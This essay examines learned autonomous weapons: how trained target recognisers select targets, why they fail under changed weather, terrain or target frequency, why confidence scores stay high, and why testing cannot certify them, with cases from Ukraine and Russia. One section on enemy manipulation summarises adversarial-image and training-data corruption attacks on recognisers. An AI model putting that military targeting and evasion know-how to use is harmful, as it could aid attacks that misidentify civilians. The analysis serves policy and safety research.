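# Unpredictable failure of learned autonomous weapons and the case for prohibiting them

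## What is a learned autonomous weapon, and in what sense is it unpredictable?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, including landmines and shipboard guns set to fire automatically at incoming missiles. In these older weapons, an engineer specified the criterion for recognising a target, such as a certain weight on a pressure plate. A learned autonomous weapon gets its criterion from machine learning, in which developers supply many labelled examples and an algorithm adjusts a program's internal numbers until the program's labels match the developers'. Critics argue that nobody can know in advance how such a weapon will behave in conditions unlike its examples, and some of them want states to prohibit it. Their argument applies only to learned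 weapons, and it depends on what they mean by "unpredictable".

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons by what they do. Under the definition in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (March 2026 version), once a person activates the weapon, it uses force without further human involvement when sensor readings of heat, light, movement, shape, weight or radio signals match a target profile. A target profile is a general description, such as the shape or infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence (AI) or be a robot or an aircraft. Bächle and Bareis note in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that the US Department of Defense uses much the same wording, but they also find it "surprisingly unclear" which technologies people mean by "autonomous weapons".

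### Who or what picks the target

Some of the confusion comes from software that finds targets but leaves the decision to people. The Israeli military's Lavender is a database of people. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe how it combines phone and messaging records, social-media connections and changes of address into a risk score for each person, and ranks people for possible attack. Gospel, another Israeli system, proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. These decision-support systems can be wrong, and people can approve their proposals too readily, but the ICRC leaves them outside its definition because a person decides whether to attack.

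Locking on to a target also falls outside it. The operator marks an object on the video feed, and onboard software keeps the drone heading for that object if jamming cuts the link. Many Ukrainian drones have this function, according to former drone operator Dmytro Zhluktenko in a Business Insider interview reported in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. Manufacturers and journalists call it "last-mile" autonomy. The label can mislead, because Wood and colleagues also apply it to weapons that make the final selection themselves, within limits an operator has set beforehand.

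The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Since the late 1980s it has selected its own targets by homing on radar emissions, a rule that a person can state in a sentence. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an early autonomous weapon whose simple tracking functions make it behave predictably.

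No engineer can list all the pixel patterns that should count as a tank, because a tank looks different from each angle, in snow, under netting or half behind a wall. Developers therefore let an algorithm extract the pattern from examples, and the result is learned target selection. Wood and colleagues quote press reports that the Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile from the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace, was trained on more than 800,000 image frames and can capture fixed targets without an operator in an emergency. They calculate that this many frames would last about four to nine hours as film, and they doubt that this is enough for a weapon. The comparison is rough, since the variety of the images matters more than their running time. Wood and colleagues also acknowledge that the developers probably chose the frames with care.

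A weapon is a learned autonomous weapon only if it selects its own targets using a trained recogniser. Much of the literature defines the category differently. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' proposed category, "AI-LAWS", includes Lavender and other software that only advises, so a finding about AI-LAWS may not hold for weapons that strike without human help. The same drone can also switch modes in flight. Ukraine said that in its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads triggered when they detected targets. These drones selected their own targets only if planners had not already assigned each one an aircraft; otherwise, they were locking on to targets chosen for them.

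### From sensor image to strike

An imaginary drone trained to attack tanks shows where the errors enter. The software receives each camera frame as a grid of, say, 640 by 640 brightness values. The frame goes into a detector, which is a neural network. It consists of a long chain of multiplications and additions, with millions of constants set during training. The detector marks regions of the frame that may contain an object. For each region, it computes one raw number for every label the developers provided, here "tank", "truck" and "background".

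A further step turns the raw numbers into confidence scores. A common formula, the softmax, raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the sum of them all. Raw numbers of 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for background become scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The detector picks the label with the highest score, and the software compares that score with a threshold that people set before the mission. If tank is on the target list and the threshold is 0.80, the region passes, the guidance system steers the weapon towards it and the warhead detonates. Designers may add conditions, such as requiring several frames in a row to pass.

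The score of 0.84 can be read as an 84 per cent chance that the object is a tank only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes, and then only in conditions like those of the check. The formula also makes the scores for tank, truck and background add up to one, even when the object is something the developers never thought of and so gave no label, such as a combine harvester.

The system can mistake a non-target for a target (a false positive) or miss a real target (a false negative). Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer but false negatives more common. Suppose the drone searches an area with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, and at a low threshold it recognises 90 per cent of the tanks and wrongly accepts 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles (its false-positive rate). Then 9 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles pass the threshold. If the drone meets the vehicles in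 random order and dives at the first that passes, it is more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a tank. A stricter threshold might accept only 2 civilian vehicles but find only 6 of the tanks. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the recogniser separates the two groups perfectly, and even a small false-positive rate can be intolerable where non-targets far outnumber targets.

An attack can also go wrong outside the recogniser. According to the ICRC, a weapon's performance depends on the design of the target profile, the accuracy of the sensor, the reliability of the software and other technology that triggers the strike, and the accuracy of the strike itself. Misidentification means treating an object or person as a kind of target that it is not, such as taking a harvester for a tank. A fault in the profile is a different kind of error. If the profile is "truck" and the drone hits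 a truck full of bread, the recogniser has worked as intended, and a drone with a better recogniser would have hit the same truck.

Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets so that the models fit on cheap onboard chips, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies study with evidence up to about the end of 2024. The study reports that modules running these models recognise targets from 1 km away on average in combat, up from 300 metres, and from 2 km in the best conditions.

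### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

The user of any autonomous weapon does not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC treats this as the central problem with these weapons, and it applies to a mine as much as to a drone with a neural network. A mine's user can understand fully how it works and still not foresee who will walk past, a problem one might call an unknown target.

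An output is unforeseeable when people cannot tell in advance what label and score the recogniser will give to something unlike its training data. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, expresses the common view that a system which derives its own rules can handle unanticipated situations, and that for the same reason nobody can fully predict what it might do. A network with fixed constants ordinarily returns the same scores each time it receives the same frame, so this unpredictability is not due to chance. Anyone who has the frame can run the network and see the scores. But there are too many possible frames of 640 by 640 grey values to test (their count has nearly a million digits), and the constants do not form a rule that a person could read and apply to a new case. People therefore know the outputs only for the frames they have tried, and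 extrapolate to the rest. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

A weapon might also keep learning after activation, so that its constants change in the field and the recogniser that attacks is no longer the one its users approved. The ICRC singles this out as a heightened concern, but it seems to matter less for the weapons now in use. CSIS describes Ukrainian developers who retrain and update their modules as conditions change, which means between missions, and a Ukrainian drone expert whom Kramer quotes called one Russian drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality". Neither account describes a drone learning in flight. Continued learning is easily confused with what engineers call drift, a decline in performance over time. Drift can happen without any further learning. For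 example, an unchanged network's outputs get worse when the enemy repaints its vehicles.

The case for treating learned autonomous weapons differently from other autonomous weapons relies on their outputs being unforeseeable. It cannot rest on the user not knowing the specific target in advance, because that objection would apply equally to mines and missile defences. An objection to continued learning would apply to few weapons known to have been fielded. Yet not knowing the target makes an unforeseeable output much more dangerous. The user of a Harpy does not know which radar will switch on, but knows that the weapon should strike a radar and can ask beforehand which radars are in the area. The user of a learned weapon does not know which objects it will meet or which of them the network will accept as targets, and no person looks at the object before the strike.

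Rule-based weapons can also fail unpredictably, so the difference is one of degree. The ICRC points out that hacking, false signals and unexpected interactions with other systems can disrupt any software, and a simple rule can be applied to a case its author forgot. But it is easier to find that case by reading the rule than by reading several million constants.

### What is in use

The autonomous weapons with the longest record defend against other weapons. Close-in systems on warships shoot at incoming missiles, and active protection systems on armoured vehicles do the same against rockets and projectiles. They don't need a learned recogniser, because speed and direction distinguish a missile from almost everything else. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons of all kinds against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. Human operators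 supervise almost all of these systems and can intervene; mines are the main exception. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening, and points to loitering munitions as one sign.

Published accounts conflict on how autonomous loitering munitions are. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Russia's Lancet and Geran-2 and Turkey's Kargu as deployed weapons with AI capabilities, and repeat reports that the Lancet can pick targets autonomously. An earlier assessment from the Institute for the Study of War, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, includes the Lancet-3 among machine-vision drones that cannot distinguish targets independently and still rely on people.

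The best-supported candidate for a learned autonomous weapon in regular use is a Russian drone, the V2U. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Ukrainian technicians who took apart intercepted V2Us found no components that would let an operator control them, but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. The study also cites reports of drones selecting targets independently in combat. The missing radio is strong evidence that no person approved the drone's strikes, but weaker evidence that software chose the targets, because a drone without a radio could also fly to a stored position. The claim that software chose the targets therefore depends heavily on the combat reports.

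People still choose most targets in Ukraine's own forces. Zhluktenko told Business Insider that all systems now on the battlefield keep a human in the loop to a considerable degree. Exceptions are being tested. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report in which a manufacturer claims that, about two years earlier, it sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* cites a Wall Street Journal report that three drones coordinated among themselves when to strike a Russian position. This does not show that the drones also selected the position.

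Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached its conclusion after more than a dozen interviews, but it counted only weapons that navigate, detect, select and strike in one package. The ICRC's definition requires only selecting and striking, and by that definition such weapons have existed for generations. The rest of the disagreement comes from secrecy. Wood and colleagues admit that some of what they write about military systems is "educated guesswork", and a video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a pilot, a lock-on function or a trained recogniser picked the truck. Anews, a Turkish outlet, likewise wrote in November 2026 that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. Wreckage can settle the question if the chip is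 readable. After a strike in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians in July 2026, Ukrainian officials were able to read the drone's chip and found in its code the types of target it had been trained to attack. Ukrainian firms encrypt their own modules so that Russia cannot read them.

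## Why does a learned target recogniser fail when conditions change?

Training reduces a recogniser's errors on the images its developers have collected. The recogniser should also make few errors on new images from the same places, seasons, cameras and viewing angles, in the same proportions, but training gives no such assurance about other images. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. The distribution is the range of images that can turn up and how often each kind does.

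The limit is already visible in the quantity that training minimises. Suppose the imaginary tank-hunting drone has only two answers. Let h(x) be 1 if the recogniser labels image x "tank" and 0 if it does not, and let f(x) be the correct answer. Its expected error in the training conditions is

ε_train(h) = E_{x ∼ D_train} [ |h(x) − f(x)| ]

The part between the bars is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. E is the average over images from the training distribution, D_train, so the formula gives the share of those images that the recogniser gets wrong. Images that never occur in D_train don't affect this average, so if D_train contains no snow, a recogniser can get every snowy image wrong and still have an expected error of zero.

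Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error in new conditions, D_use. Leaving out a small allowance for working with a limited number of images, it is

ε_use(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½ d(D_train, D_use) + λ

The distance d compares the two sets of conditions by how often recognisers of the same design disagree with each other. Any two such recognisers have one rate of disagreement on the training images and another on the new images, and half of d is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. Disagreement matters because two recognisers that agree in summer but disagree in winter cannot both be right in winter, and the summer images don't show which one is wrong. The last term, λ, is the lowest error, summed over both sets of conditions, that any single recogniser of that design could achieve.

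With a training error of 2 per cent, a half-distance of 30 per cent and a λ of 5 per cent, the ceiling on the error is 37 per cent. The true error might be 3 per cent, since the theorem only rules out errors above 37 per cent. When the two sets of images are easy to tell apart, as summer and winter scenes are, the half-distance can approach 100 per cent, and the theorem then doesn't rule out any error rate.

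An army could estimate d by flying over the new area and collecting unlabelled images. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that even this is hard in practice, because it requires a search over all pairs of recognisers. Estimating λ is harder still, because someone has to establish what the objects in the new images really were. Ben-David and colleagues were mainly interested in cases where λ is small, such as spam filtering and classifying opinions in text, where people in both settings mostly agree on the right answer. An army can't assume such agreement in a war.

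### Appearance, frequency and meaning

A change in conditions can alter how a target looks without changing what it is. Snow softens a tank's outline and makes it stand out less from the ground, and smoke hides parts of it. A camera on a steeply diving drone captures the tank's roof, while the training images may have shown mostly sides. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of cameras that detect drones, describes how season and weather together alter both the scene and the contrast between target and background. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and Bastian, 2025) presents simulated aerial image sets in six kinds of weather, with a separate detector for each, so that researchers can study how a detector performs in weather it was not trained for.

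The frequency of targets can change even when every vehicle looks exactly as it did in training. Suppose a recogniser detects 98 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly identifies 1 per cent of non-military vehicles as military. Its developers tested it on a set in which half the vehicles were military, but a commander then sends it over a town where one vehicle in a thousand is military.

| Per 100,000 vehicles | Half are military | One in 1,000 is military |
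|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 50,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 49,000 | 98 |
| False alarms | 500 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 99% | 9% |
| Share of all vehicles labelled wrongly | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The recogniser is no worse at telling military from civilian vehicles over the town, but about ten out of eleven of its alarms there are false. Its overall error falls slightly, because it is better at dismissing civilian vehicles than at finding military ones, and a larger share of the vehicles there are civilian. Expected error does not reflect the rise in false alarms because it counts a missed tank and an attack on a bus equally and averages over everything the drone passes. For nine alarms in ten to be correct over the town, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,200.

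Meaning changes when the same image calls for a different label. Suppose an army abandons its trucks and civilians start driving them to market. The label "military" was correct when the developers trained the recogniser, but it is now wrong, even though the trucks look the same. If such trucks make up a tenth of all objects in both the old and the new conditions, any single recogniser must mislabel each truck in one or the other, so λ is at least 10 per cent. A sharper camera or a larger network would not help, because the image does not show whether a farmer or a soldier is using the truck. Ben-David and colleagues include a separate term for changed labels in a simpler version of their theorem, and say that they expect it to be small. It may be small over one week on a static front, but much larger after a retreat or a ceasefire.

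### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

A network can also fail because it never relied much on the vehicle itself. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label. If every tank in the training images stands in the same field, and the other images have different backgrounds, the texture of the field predicts the label as well as the shape of the turret does. Researchers call reliance on such patterns shortcut learning.

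The best military evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar, which builds images of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years researchers have tested recognition on MSTAR, a US collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks. Networks now label about 99 per cent of its standard test images correctly. But as *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) explains, the collectors often recorded all the images of one vehicle type against the same background.

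Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of each MSTAR image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on the frames. The network correctly identified the missing vehicle 73 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. The ground therefore contains information that helps identify the vehicle, but a network given the whole image may not use it, since Shaya also got 98.5 per cent accuracy from the central part of the image alone.

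Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured which parts of an image networks use when they are given all of it. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. They replaced the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground in each image with noise, in every combination, and calculated how much each region added to the network's raw score for the correct label. The ground contributed between 27 and 50 per cent across eight networks. In the network with the highest test accuracy, the ground contributed 50 per cent and the vehicle 27 per cent.

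A recogniser that relies on the ground around a target becomes less accurate when the ground changes. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger benchmark, with 40 types of civilian vehicle recorded by drone-borne radar in five scenes. Shaya trained a network on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it in the other three, a city, a factory and a wood. Accuracy was 97 per cent on new images from the training scenes and 23 per cent in the other three. When Shaya blanked out the surroundings in both training and testing, accuracy in those three scenes rose to 31 per cent, so relying on the surroundings had caused some of the errors.

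Most of the loss remained, however, so the shortcut seems to explain only part of it. The size of that part is unclear because the "vehicle only" images still contained a good deal of ground. Shaya kept a square of 80 by 80 pixels around each vehicle, while the median vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45. Buildings and trees also change how the vehicle itself appears, by casting radar shadows over it and adding echoes of their own.

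Writers on AI have long illustrated shortcuts with a different story, in which the US Army trains a network to find tanks in photographs. The network does perfectly in the laboratory but no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests, and someone notices that the photographer took all the tank pictures on cloudy days. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, in which the giveaway is variously the weather, the time of day or the processing of the film. It finds no primary source for any of them and concludes that the episode probably never happened, and that the story may have grown out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. It also explains that the network in a similar popular story, which told wolves from dogs by the snow, was one that researchers had trained badly on purpose to see whether people would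 notice. The essay accepts that biased datasets are a real problem but argues that the tank story exaggerates it. The radar studies are better evidence, since they report their methods and other researchers can repeat them.

### How far accuracy falls

How much accuracy a recogniser loses depends heavily on which conditions change. *ATRNet-STAR* compares ten recognition methods under several kinds of change. Three of them show this pattern: SARATR-X, a large network pretrained on radar images; ConvNeXt, a standard network pretrained on photographs; and HDANet, a radar network that also learns to outline the vehicle.

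| Accuracy in naming the vehicle type (%) | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt | HDANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions like those in training | 96.4 | 96.0 | 89.1 |
| New radar frequency band | 89.2 | 88.4 | 79.5 |
| New polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6 | 83.1 | 63.1 |
| Steeper viewing angles | 39.9 | 43.1 | 32.9 |
| Vehicles seen from other sides | 26.4 | 21.1 | 16.4 |
| New scenes | 19.5 | 16.5 | 33.6 |

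SARATR-X scores 7 points lower on a new frequency band and 77 points lower on new scenes. The networks had fewer training images in the tests with changed conditions, which probably explains some of the drop. But the smaller training set cannot explain most of the drop on new scenes, because Shaya's network trained on the same two simple scenes and did very well on images of them that it had not seen before.

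The benchmark shows that a network can lose most of its ability to tell vehicles apart when the setting changes from open ground to a town, but these figures are not the rates at which a weapon would misidentify targets. The networks had to choose among 40 types, and confusing two makes of small car counted as an error, though that mistake could be harmless in a weapon that attacks only tanks. The benchmark also contains no military vehicles, so it cannot show how often a network would mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one.

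Drones also carry thermal cameras, which form images from heat. In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) took a detector pretrained on colour photographs and trained it further on thermal surveillance images of pedestrians. They then disturbed the test images in 14 ways and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the detector misses people or marks things that are not people. The detector scored 93.7 on the original images, 50.9 with simulated fog, 13.5 with simulated snow and zero with reduced contrast. These disturbances are standard filters for photographs, here at their strongest setting. Real snow cools surfaces and looks different in thermal images, so the score of 13.5 is a sign that the detector is fragile but does not predict how it would perform in real snow.

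Vehicle detectors trained on aerial images of one region do worse in another, where the roads, vehicles and light differ. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory, studied this problem in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, using photographs from places that included New Zealand and Utah. They generated artificial images in the style of the new region and trained detectors on them, which raised average precision by 4 to 23 per cent compared with training on the old region alone. The method requires real images from the new region, and someone must label whether each one contains a vehicle. An army can get these images for a front line it watches every day, but less easily for a town it has never flown over.

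### Large pretrained models

Large vision models have been trained on far more varied images than a small weapon recogniser, but the evidence so far is mixed on whether they cope better with change. SARATR-X, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, handled a new frequency band and a new polarisation well, as the table shows, but failed on new scenes. In Shaya's tests it also relied more on the background than ConvNeXt did. With the vehicle blanked out, it still identified 79 per cent of MSTAR vehicles, against 73 per cent for ConvNeXt. Shaya suggests that pretraining on radar images teaches a network the texture of terrain especially well, but has not tested this.

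The thermal study is more encouraging. Medeiros and colleagues also tested the original detector, which had never seen a thermal image. It scored 33.7 in simulated snow, compared with 13.5 for the version they had trained further. The specialised training had evidently removed some of the robustness the detector had gained from photographs. When they averaged the constants of the two versions, the merged detector scored 96.1 on the original images and 66.0 in snow, better than either version alone. Merging adds no computation when the detector is used, but the merged detector scored only 10.6 on images with reduced contrast.

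General-purpose models that handle both text and images did poorly in the aerial study. Fang and colleagues asked models from the BLIP-2, InternVL3 and Gemini families, with no extra training, whether an aerial photograph contained a car. They attribute the weak results to a shortage of aerial views in the models' training data. Newer models may well do better, but the largest need far more computing power than the cheap onboard chips in Ukrainian drones provide. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for detecting surface landmines from drones and ground robots, larger versions of the same detectors did not consistently do better in new conditions. Pretraining seems to help most when the pretraining images contain the kind of variation the weapon will meet.

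### Can anyone forecast the loss?

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared the accuracy of many networks on familiar and on changed images, including satellite photographs and pictures from wildlife cameras in new locations. The two accuracies rose together closely, so a network's accuracy on familiar images predicted its accuracy on changed ones with some precision. This influential result is evidence against the suggestion, sometimes made by critics of learned weapons, that a network's behaviour in new conditions is unpredictable. The paper also reports exceptions, including some artificial disturbances and a set of tissue images from a different hospital.

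If this pattern held for weapons, developers could expect the best network at home to remain the best in the field, but they could not tell how accurate it would be there without labelled images from the new conditions to fit the line. The pattern also does not hold for every shift. Across the ten radar methods in *ATRNet-STAR*, accuracy in familiar conditions has a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy in a new frequency band (1 would be a perfect straight line), but only 0.02, practically zero, with accuracy in new scenes. Of the three methods in the table, HDANet was among the weaker on every row except new scenes, where it beat all nine other methods. Ten methods are a small sample, but *SULAND v2* also reports that its ranking of detectors changed between familiar and new conditions.

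Accuracy can also decline steadily as conditions move further from those in training. Shaya trained networks at some radar viewing angles and tested them at others. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. A weapon's computer usually has a reading of its viewing angle and could in principle hold fire when the gap is too large. But even at a gap of 15 degrees, accuracy ranged from 37 to 73 per cent depending on which angles were involved. No instrument can measure how far a street differs from those in the training images the way one can measure an angle.

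### Why the confidence score can stay high

Ordinary training does not ensure that a recogniser's confidence score falls when its accuracy does. If the score did fall, the recogniser would be much less dangerous, because the weapon would then hold its fire. During training, the algorithm usually reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. The penalty is 0.17 for a score of 0.84 and 0.01 for a score of 0.99, so the algorithm keeps raising the score even after the network has the right answer. It applies no penalty for a high score on an image outside the training set.

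The softmax formula adds to the problem because its output depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. For the imaginary drone, raw numbers of 4, 2 and 1 gave "tank" a score of 0.84. Suppose an unfamiliar object has an exaggerated version of one feature that the network associates with tanks, such as a long straight edge, and all three raw numbers double. The score for tank rises to 0.98, although there is no more evidence of a tank than before, and the object may be a harvester with its unloading pipe extended. In other cases an unfamiliar object produces raw numbers that are close together, and the score drops. Engineers try to use such signs to detect unfamiliar inputs, but how well this works has to be tested.

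Shaya found a related failure with incomplete training data. The network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, and of 10 other types only at an angle 45 degrees away. It identified those 10 types correctly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when no type had training images at the test angle. It labelled nearly 90 per cent of their images as one of the other 30 types, whereas random guessing among all 40 labels would have done so about 75 per cent of the time. Apparently the network had learned to associate the test angle with those 30 types. Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, but the study reports only the labels the network chose, not the scores. It is therefore good evidence that gaps in training data produce wrong names instead of spread-out guesses, but weaker evidence that the network was confident in those names.

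A network's scores can be misleading even when the images are all of a familiar kind. Suppose developers have checked, on a test set with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, that a score of 0.99 means a 99 per cent chance that the vehicle is military. In a town where one vehicle in a thousand is military, the same score on the same kind of image means a chance of about 9 per cent. The developers could correct for this if they knew the proportion in the town, but a drone that flies from a trench line to a village would need a new correction during the flight.

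### When the enemy changes the conditions

An enemy, unlike the weather, looks for a recogniser's weak points. Armies have long used decoys and camouflage, and a good decoy deceives people as well as software. Small alterations that a person would ignore can also make a learned recogniser mislabel an object. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers altered images slightly and networks then labelled a school bus an ostrich and a turtle a rifle. In another experiment, researchers used a cheap projector to change the light on a real stop sign, and a recogniser classified it as a speed limit sign.

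Expected error is a poor guide to this danger, because it depends on an assumption about how often each image turns up. If a network gets one image in a million wrong, its expected error is negligible, but an enemy who finds that image can present it every time. The enemy can also choose whether to hide tanks from the recogniser or to draw fire onto harmless objects by making them look like targets. Amoroso and colleagues warn that manipulation could lead to attacks on friendly troops or on people whom the law protects. They add that an attacker may corrupt the training data beforehand, or probe a finished network to extract information about that data.

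Amoroso and colleagues argued in 2022 that no patch exists for altered inputs or corrupted data, because the weakness is inherent in current methods. The US defence research agency DARPA already had a programme to develop defences at the time. The experiments they cite also used ordinary image classifiers, and a stationary sign in front of a projector is easier to manipulate than a vehicle that a drone approaches from an unknown direction. Such an attack becomes easier the more the enemy knows about the network. Enemies do recover crashed drones, and if the chip is readable, they can test camouflage against the recogniser itself.

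## Can testing reveal these failures before the weapon is used?

With enough trials, testing can show that a recogniser makes few mistakes in the conditions in which engineers test it. Suppose each trial shows the imaginary tank-hunting drone one civilian vehicle, and the drone wrongly accepts such a vehicle with probability p. The chance that it makes no mistake in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a clean series:

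(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a drone makes no mistakes in 300 trials, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a mistake, or about 47,000 if the drone makes one. The 95 per cent confidence means that a drone with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would get through 30,000 trials without a mistake at most 5 per cent of the time.

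A drone's true error rate must be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. With a true rate of 1 in 20,000, it would complete the series cleanly only 22 per cent of the time, and with a rate of 1 in 100,000, 74 per cent. The recogniser used over the town with few military vehicles needed a similarly low false-positive rate, about 1 in 9,200, and showing that takes some 27,600 clean encounters.

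The trials also have to be independent. Filming 300 trucks for 100 frames each produces 30,000 frames, but a network that gets one frame of a truck right will usually get the next one right too. If all frames of a truck give the same result, the test amounts to 300 trials, and the limit is 1 in 100.

Engineers can test a recogniser without firing anything, by flying its camera over vehicles or running it on recordings. An army could probably afford thirty thousand trials of this kind, although that many would be impossible if each one used up a missile. The number of trials is therefore not the main obstacle.

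### What a clean record covers

The calculation is valid only if the test vehicles are a random sample of those the drone will meet. Suppose all 30,000 trials are clean, but only 300 of them took place in snow. The limit for the whole mixture is 1 in 10,000, but the snowy trials alone support a limit of only 1 in 100. An army that uses the drone in snow can rely only on the second figure, and it would have no figure to rely on if none of the trials had taken place in snow.

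Testing every condition separately soon becomes unmanageable. Four kinds of weather, five kinds of terrain, three times of day and four viewing angles make 240 combinations, and testing each one 30,000 times would take 7.2 million trials. Engineers can reduce that number by assuming that a network which works in fog and in forest also works in foggy forest. The radar benchmarks, where accuracy collapsed in new scenes, give reason to check that assumption.

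The Pentagon has traditionally graded new technology on a coarse scale of readiness levels, from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a model can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose judging AI components on five further criteria, including the quality of the data and the evidence for trusting the system. One criterion covers error rates, stress tests and deliberate attempts to break the system. They admit that complete confidence is impossible and leave decision-makers to judge what error rate a mission can tolerate.

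### Networks with equal scores

Even a large test may fail to distinguish a sound network from a fragile one. Suppose developers train two networks on the same images of tanks in fields. One learns to rely on the turret and the other on the texture of the field. Both label 99 per cent of the test images correctly, but the second will do far worse in a town. Engineers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score do not determine which of many possible networks the developers get.

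D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020) made the problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained sets of networks that were identical except for the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the starting constants and the order of the images. Networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina scored almost equally on ordinary test images, but their scores differed much more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Networks for everyday photographs showed the same pattern when the researchers pixelated the images, although their scores varied little on some other altered images.

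*Accuracy on the Line* found that, in many comparisons, the network that was best on familiar images was also best on changed ones. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported exceptions in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*. When they deliberately trained varied networks on tissue images from several hospitals, some of those that did better on familiar hospitals did worse on a new one. They argue that earlier studies could miss this because the networks they compared were too similar. Choosing the network with the highest test score for a weapon can therefore occasionally mean choosing one that does worse in the field.

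D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, each designed around a change that the developers expect. A stress test in a town would expose the network that relies on fields. Such tests work for changes that somebody has thought of and can reproduce.

### Keeping the weapon within tested conditions

Engineers can also restrict the weapon instead of trying to test it everywhere. An operating envelope sets out the places, times, weather and target types for which a weapon has been tested and approved. A drone approved only for attacking warships on the open sea, in daylight and clear weather, operates in much less varied conditions than one that attacks vehicles in towns, so engineers can sample those conditions much more thoroughly.

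The weapon can enforce some limits itself by holding fire when its satellite position is outside a set area, its clock has passed a set hour or its camera points down too steeply. Such limits help even if the recogniser is poor, because a drone confined to an area without civilians cannot attack civilians elsewhere. The protection then comes mostly from the choice of area, and it lasts only as long as people know who is there. Jamming can also falsify the satellite position.

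Other limits depend on facts the drone cannot measure, such as whether farmers have begun driving abandoned army trucks. Conditions can also change between approval and attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives an example in which reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks and a brigade sends a drone swarm against it 20 minutes later. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The question in the article is whether the swarm may now search the area for single tanks. This would be a different task for the recogniser from the one the commander approved, because it would have to pick out single, half-hidden vehicles from whatever else is there, rather than a column in the open.

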